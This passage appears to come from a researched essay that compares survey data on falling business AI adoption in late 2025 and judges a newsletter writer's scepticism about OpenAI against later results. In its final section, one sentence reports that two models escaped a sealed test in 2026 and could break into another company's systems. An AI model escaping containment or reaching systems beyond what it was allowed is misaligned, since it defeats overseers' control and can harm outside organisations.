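Official data that autumn favoured the sceptics. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods and services". The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the bureau's 20 November release to estimate that the share, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop among firms of more than 250 people. Fortune's *Is the AI bubble about to burst* (2025) had described a similar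 dip in September, noticed by Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, from 13.5% to about 12% among larger companies. Only businesses with fewer than four employees were still steadily taking up AI. Companies' plans for the next six months, however, levelled off rather than fell.

Private estimates were higher but also showed use levelling off or falling. The payments company Ramp put use among American companies at around 40% and found that it had stopped growing, while a Stanford economist's survey found that use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September, according to Futurism. The level depends heavily on the method. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites an estimate that 5.4% of American firms used AI in February 2024, up from 3.7% the previous September, but the same researchers got 20% when they weighted firms by employment. That is well above The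 Economist's figure for late 2025, although hardly anyone thinks use halved between the two dates.

Fortune acknowledged that the dip might be temporary, and a few months of weaker figures couldn't show that adoption had peaked. Still, The Economist's 11% was a small share three years into the generative AI boom, and far short of the transformation Altman describes.

### Where he credits progress

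Spencer sometimes praises AI models, especially those OpenAI didn't make. While attacking the Ghibli images, he calls Gemini 2.5 Pro "an incredible model" and Google a "superior model builder". He complains that OpenAI can't match Google, Anthropic or the Chinese laboratories "any longer", which implies that it once could. He seems to have believed that models were improving quickly but that OpenAI was falling behind.

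AI Supremacy has since covered agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, in a similar spirit. "Grok Bot vs Dots: Which is the better personal agent?", from November 2026, compares OpenAI's Dots with a rival product. Its subtitle describes the year's many personal assistants as "almost prehistoric compared to what comes next already". The post is unsigned, but Spencer is the likeliest author because it opens with a greeting and the week's technology news, as a regular columnist might. If he wrote it, he now expects rapid progress and counts an OpenAI product as part of it. Guests who write the tool guides are also enthusiastic about AI, but that isn't evidence of Spencer's own view.

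OpenAI's later results count heavily against what Spencer wrote about reasoning. In July 2025, less than four months after the Ghibli post, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal in a contest that requires full written proofs. Riemer and Peter noted that the two models that escaped their sealed test in 2026 were capable enough to break into another company's systems. Earlier models also played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, according to Aidan Clark of OpenAI, whom Siegler cites. The idea that OpenAI's models can reason can no longer be called fantastical, and the charge of uselessness is also harder to defend. Whether the models are leading to AGI still depends on what the term means, but Spencer's confident dismissal looks much weaker than it did in April 2025. These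 results are evidence of capability, but they don't make OpenAI profitable or show whether Altman believed his own forecasts when he made them.
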